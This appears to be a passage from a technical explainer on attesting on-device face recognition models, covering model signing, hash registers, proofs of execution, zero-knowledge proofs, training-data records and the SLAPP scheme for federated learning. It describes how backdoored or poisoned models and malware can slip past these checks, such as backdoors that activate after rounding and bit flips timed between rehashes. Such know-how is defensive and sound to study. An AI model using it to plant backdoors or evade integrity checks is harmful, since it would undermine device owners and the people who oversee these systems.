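| One weight changed, malware writes 342 into the reply | 342 | No | Yes | Reject |
| One weight changed, malware resends yesterday's reply | 342 | Yes | No | Reject |

An attacker could quickly find other weights whose toy hash is also 812. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

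The server can detect that the model isn't approved, but not whether the change was harmful. An official update also produces an unknown value until somebody adds it to the list. Devices therefore usually send the individual measurements too, and the server checks that they reproduce the signed register value. This also keeps the list short, because five versions of the operating system, four of the face program and six of the model give 120 possible register values but only 15 hashes to approve.

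### Changes after loading, and compressed versions

The register records what the device loaded, so it doesn't change if a bit flips in the model's memory an hour later. The device would still report the same value, 342, with a valid signature and the current challenge. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, explains that a new challenge forces the device to make a new signature but not new measurements, so sending one doesn't help.

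To detect a flipped bit, the device has to rehash the weights in memory or keep them in memory with built-in integrity checks, as Apple's enclave does. If the device rehashes the weights every ten minutes, an attacker who flips a bit and restores it between checks may never be caught.

Compressing a model by rounding its weights changes the file, so the approved hash of the full-precision model cannot be used to verify the 8-bit version. A maker that ships 8-bit and 4-bit versions for three kinds of processor may need six approved hashes. It should also test each version before approving it, because some backdoors become active only after rounding.

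Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a signed record that links each compressed model to its original. The record would contain the hashes of both models, the hash of the compression tool and the rounding error in each layer. A device could then reject a model with unusually large errors. The tool's hash would help detect tampering with the tool, provided the maker knows the correct hash. The error limits would do little against a backdoor designed for ordinary rounding. In the earlier example, weights of 0.26 became 0.3, an error of 0.04, which is within the normal maximum of 0.05 for that grid. The proposal was one company's draft and expired in October 2026 without becoming a standard.

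### "The supplier signed this model"

Model signing is the most developed way to provide a server's list of approved hashes. The supplier signs the model with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the files haven't changed since it signed them.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The format lists the hash of every file in a model and puts one signature on the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so the supplier doesn't have to change the model's own format. A single signature is useful for a face system with three networks. If each network were signed separately, an attacker could combine the current detector with an old liveness check that has a known weakness, and every signature would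 still be valid.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. The device should check the signature just before it loads the model, and whoever compresses or retrains the model has to sign the new version.

Computing the hashes is the main burden on the device. In the microcontroller tests by Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, a step that consisted mostly of hashing 256 kilobytes took about 0.65 seconds. At that rate, hashing a one-megabyte face network would take about 2.6 seconds, which is acceptable at start-up but not before every unlock. A phone's processor is much faster.

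Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the format to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, and OpenSSF reports a prototype for Google's model-sharing site Kaggle. A phone maker that delivers its face network inside a signed system update probably has much of this protection already, so it would benefit less from the format than the apps that Wei and colleagues attacked by replacing model files.

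A signature proves only where a model came from, not that it is free of backdoors, and the Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee robustness. Someone who edits the last layer of a public face network can sign the result under their own name and upload it. The signature is therefore useful only if the developer has decided in advance whose models to accept.

### "This device ran this model on this input"

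A device can load an approved model and then report a match without running it, so a server that relies on the result needs evidence about the computation itself.

*Practical Attestation for Edge Devices Running Compute Heavy Machine Learning Applications* (Abidi, Kumar and Sen, 2021) addresses part of this problem. The researchers used a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and one of their test applications identified people entering a building. Hashing the whole operating system kernel stopped the application for about two seconds, so they divided the kernel into 2,130 pieces and had the processor's isolated mode hash one random piece at a time, at random moments.

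If malware occupies k of n pieces and keeps moving between them, the chance that it escapes l checks is

((n − k) / n)ˡ

Malware that infects about ten pieces would escape 1,608 checks roughly once in 2,000 attempts. Malware that fits into a single piece would escape 47% of the time, so the device would need many more checks to be confident of finding it.

The checks raised the face application's average processing time only slightly, from 1.36 to 1.40 seconds. Malware detection took 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 18.9 for an earlier method. The speed-up of 50 to 80 times that the paper highlights comes from its other two applications, which measured air pollution and controlled traffic lights.

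However, this method shows only that the operating system is intact. The operating system can then check the application's files, but nothing connects a particular result to a particular model and picture. A more direct approach is to have isolated hardware sign them together:

signature = Sign(K; H(model), H(input), output, challenge)

Sharif proposes a similar scheme for AI services and wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed each output this way. The signature can be trusted only if the key K is protected. If any program on the device could use K, malware could sign an invented result.

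With a proof of execution, the hardware produces a signature only if a specified function ran from its first instruction to its last and returned the reported output. Researchers developed such proofs for small embedded devices. The design by Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes accepts any function, so it could in principle cover biometric recognition, but they tested it only on sensor readings and training.

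Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the trusted hardware with mathematics. The maker publishes the hash C of an approved model. The device then proves that it knows weights W and an input x for which

H(W) = C and f(W, x) = y

where f is the network's calculation and y is the result. The server learns y but neither the weights nor the face. To make the proof, the device has to express the whole calculation as equations, and this takes far more work than running the network. That makes the method a poor fit for a battery-powered phone or a cheap door terminal.

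The proof also doesn't establish where the input x came from. Malware could run the approved model on an old picture of the owner and produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the camera would have to sign each picture, which means trusting hardware again.

### "This model was trained on this dataset"

Developers can also sign a statement about a model's training data. One way to identify a large dataset is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of its files in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. For four pictures with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is

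H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )

To prove that the third picture is in the dataset, the developer supplies d and H(a, b). Anyone who has the picture can recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. In a dataset of a million pictures, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Sharif would have the developer sign the root and include the hash of the signed root in the model's own signed record. This would show that the developer named a particular dataset, but not that the developer trained the model on it. A dishonest developer could publish the root of a clean dataset and train on a poisoned one.

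For stronger evidence, isolated hardware has to watch the training. It would hash the data as the training program reads it, and at the end sign

H(data), H(training program), H(starting weights), H(final weights)

The starting weights matter because many developers begin with a downloaded network. If the record left them out, an attacker could start with a backdoored network, train it briefly on clean pictures and claim that it was trained only on clean data.

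Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating the system that built a model as another computer that has to provide evidence, and tracing that evidence back to hardware the buyer accepts. An ordinary signature may not show whether the supplier's training system met the buyer's requirements.

Detailed records of how a model was made are at an early stage. The Coalition for Secure AI places them at the highest of its three maturity levels, above simple signatures. According to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), separate groups had recently started work on checking models with graphics processors and on recording the models' full history. The cost for a large face recognition network is hard to estimate, since the isolation would have to cover every machine and graphics processor in the training run. The evidence would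 also depend on the kind of server hardware that Battering RAM and similar attacks target.

Even a perfect record of training data wouldn't reveal poisoned pictures, because it would list them along with the rest. Such records would mainly be useful after someone discovers that a public dataset is poisoned. A maker with complete records can then find every model trained on that dataset, including compressed versions, and withdraw them.

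### "This update came from real sensor readings"

In federated learning, a compromised phone can invent samples, or skip training and send whatever update the attacker wants. SLAPP, by Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, uses proofs of execution to stop both.

It runs on small Arm processors with TrustZone-M, which divides the chip into an ordinary side and a secure side. The sensor and training programs run on the ordinary side, where malware may be present. The secure side contains the signing key and a small checking program. One run works as follows:

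1. The server sends a signed request that names a function F, its input I and a counter c, which increases with every request.
2. The secure side checks the signature and the counter. It disables interrupts, so that no other program can run, and computes h = H(program memory, F, I, c).
3. The function starts and passes its stored data to the secure side, which compares their hash with the one it saved after the last approved run.
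4. The function does its work. If it changes the stored data, the secure side saves the new hash.
5. The secure side signs H(h, O), where O is the function's output. The server knows what the program memory should contain, so it can recalculate h and check the signature.

For federated learning, the server first requests a run that empties the device's dataset. It then requests a separate run to add each sensor reading as a sample, and a final run to train the model. The server receives the model update and the proofs, but not the samples.

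Suppose malware controls everything on the ordinary side. The security argument is that every way of falsifying the update prevents a valid proof:

| Attempt | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Replace the sensor or training program | The hash of program memory changes |
| Edit stored samples between runs | Their hash no longer matches the saved one |
| Alter the data during training | Other programs can't interrupt |
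| Change the update before sending it | The signature covers the original update |
| Reuse an old request | Its counter is too low |

The proof doesn't contain the stored samples or anything calculated directly from them, so it reveals no more about them than the update already does.

The prototype used a 110-megahertz processor with 256 kilobytes of working memory. The devices recorded electricity use every hour for five days, then trained an eight-neuron network to predict demand. Training took 3.8 seconds, of which the proof accounted for about 0.7. Each sensor reading also took about 0.7 seconds, of which reading the meter and storing the result took only about 8 milliseconds. The 120 readings therefore took about 82 seconds instead of about one second, which hardly matters over five days.

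The paper reports that SLAPP takes less than 1% extra time compared with a simpler design that also produces proofs but runs everything on the secure side. Compared with ordinary federated training, the extra time was about 3% for a training run of 23 seconds, not counting the time spent collecting the samples. The version with the fastest cryptography added 17.5 kilobytes of secure code. With signatures designed to resist quantum computers, one run took about 20 seconds.

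Nobody has shown that this method would work for faces. A single 112 by 112 colour crop takes about 37 kilobytes, so the test device could hold six of them and nothing else. A phone has far more memory, but it also has far more software, and hashing all that software before every picture would be impractical. The maker would have to isolate a small recognition program and hash only that. Disabling interrupts throughout training would also freeze a door terminal, although the researchers describe a variant that locks the relevant memory and lets other programs run.

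If a maker solved these problems, SLAPP would block the scaled updates that let one device replace the shared model. The attacker would instead have to influence what the sensors record. In the experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, poisoning only the data took far more devices. SLAPP also makes fake devices much harder to register, because each needs a key that the server recognises.

### What valid evidence leaves open

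A genuine camera and genuine software can still record a staged scene. For example, someone could hold printed faces with a trigger pattern in front of a phone that takes part in federated training, and SLAPP would certify the resulting update. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes claim to separate poisoned from authentic data with 100% accuracy, but they exclude manipulated surroundings and physical attacks on the hardware. They suggest combining their method with robust averaging on the server.

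Templates are particularly hard to attest because each owner's template is different and may change after an unlock, while a model has a fixed hash that its maker can approve. A device could save the template's hash after every approved update, as SLAPP does with its samples. This would detect changes made directly in storage, but not gradual poisoning through the camera.

Attestation can also make people easier to track. If a phone signs with the same key for every app, companies can compare their records and recognise the phone, even if its owner uses different names. A maker can avoid this by giving many phones the same key, but if that key leaks, attestations from all of those phones become suspect. Shared keys also make it easier for malware to forward a challenge to a clean phone and return that phone's reply. To rule this out, the server needs to know which phone signed, which the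 owner may want to hide. A separate key for each app would be a reasonable compromise, since each app could recognise a returning phone but couldn't match it to other apps' records.

A door terminal that has lost its network connection can't get a server's approval when someone arrives, but it can still make some checks locally. For instance, its security chip can release the key that decrypts the templates only if the register holds the approved value. In the toy example, a terminal with the altered model would reach 373 and could not decrypt its templates. But if the maker had withdrawn approval for 342 that morning, an offline terminal would not have received the notice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that working offline can delay patches and oversight.

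Microsoft recommends treating approval as a lease that the device has to renew with fresh evidence. The length of the lease is a compromise. With a 24-hour lease, a terminal might use a withdrawn model for up to a day, but a longer network failure would stop face recognition at the door, so the building would need another way to let people in, such as a badge and PIN.

The same guidance recommends collecting evidence about both the device and the model, because a poisoned model can run on an approved device and a trusted model can run on a compromised one. It also recommends having a separate program with fixed rules decide which of a model's outputs to act on, and requiring independent approval for actions with serious consequences. For example, a face recognition terminal at a server room door could also require a badge. An accomplice who activates a backdoor in a correctly signed and attested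 model would still need to steal a badge.
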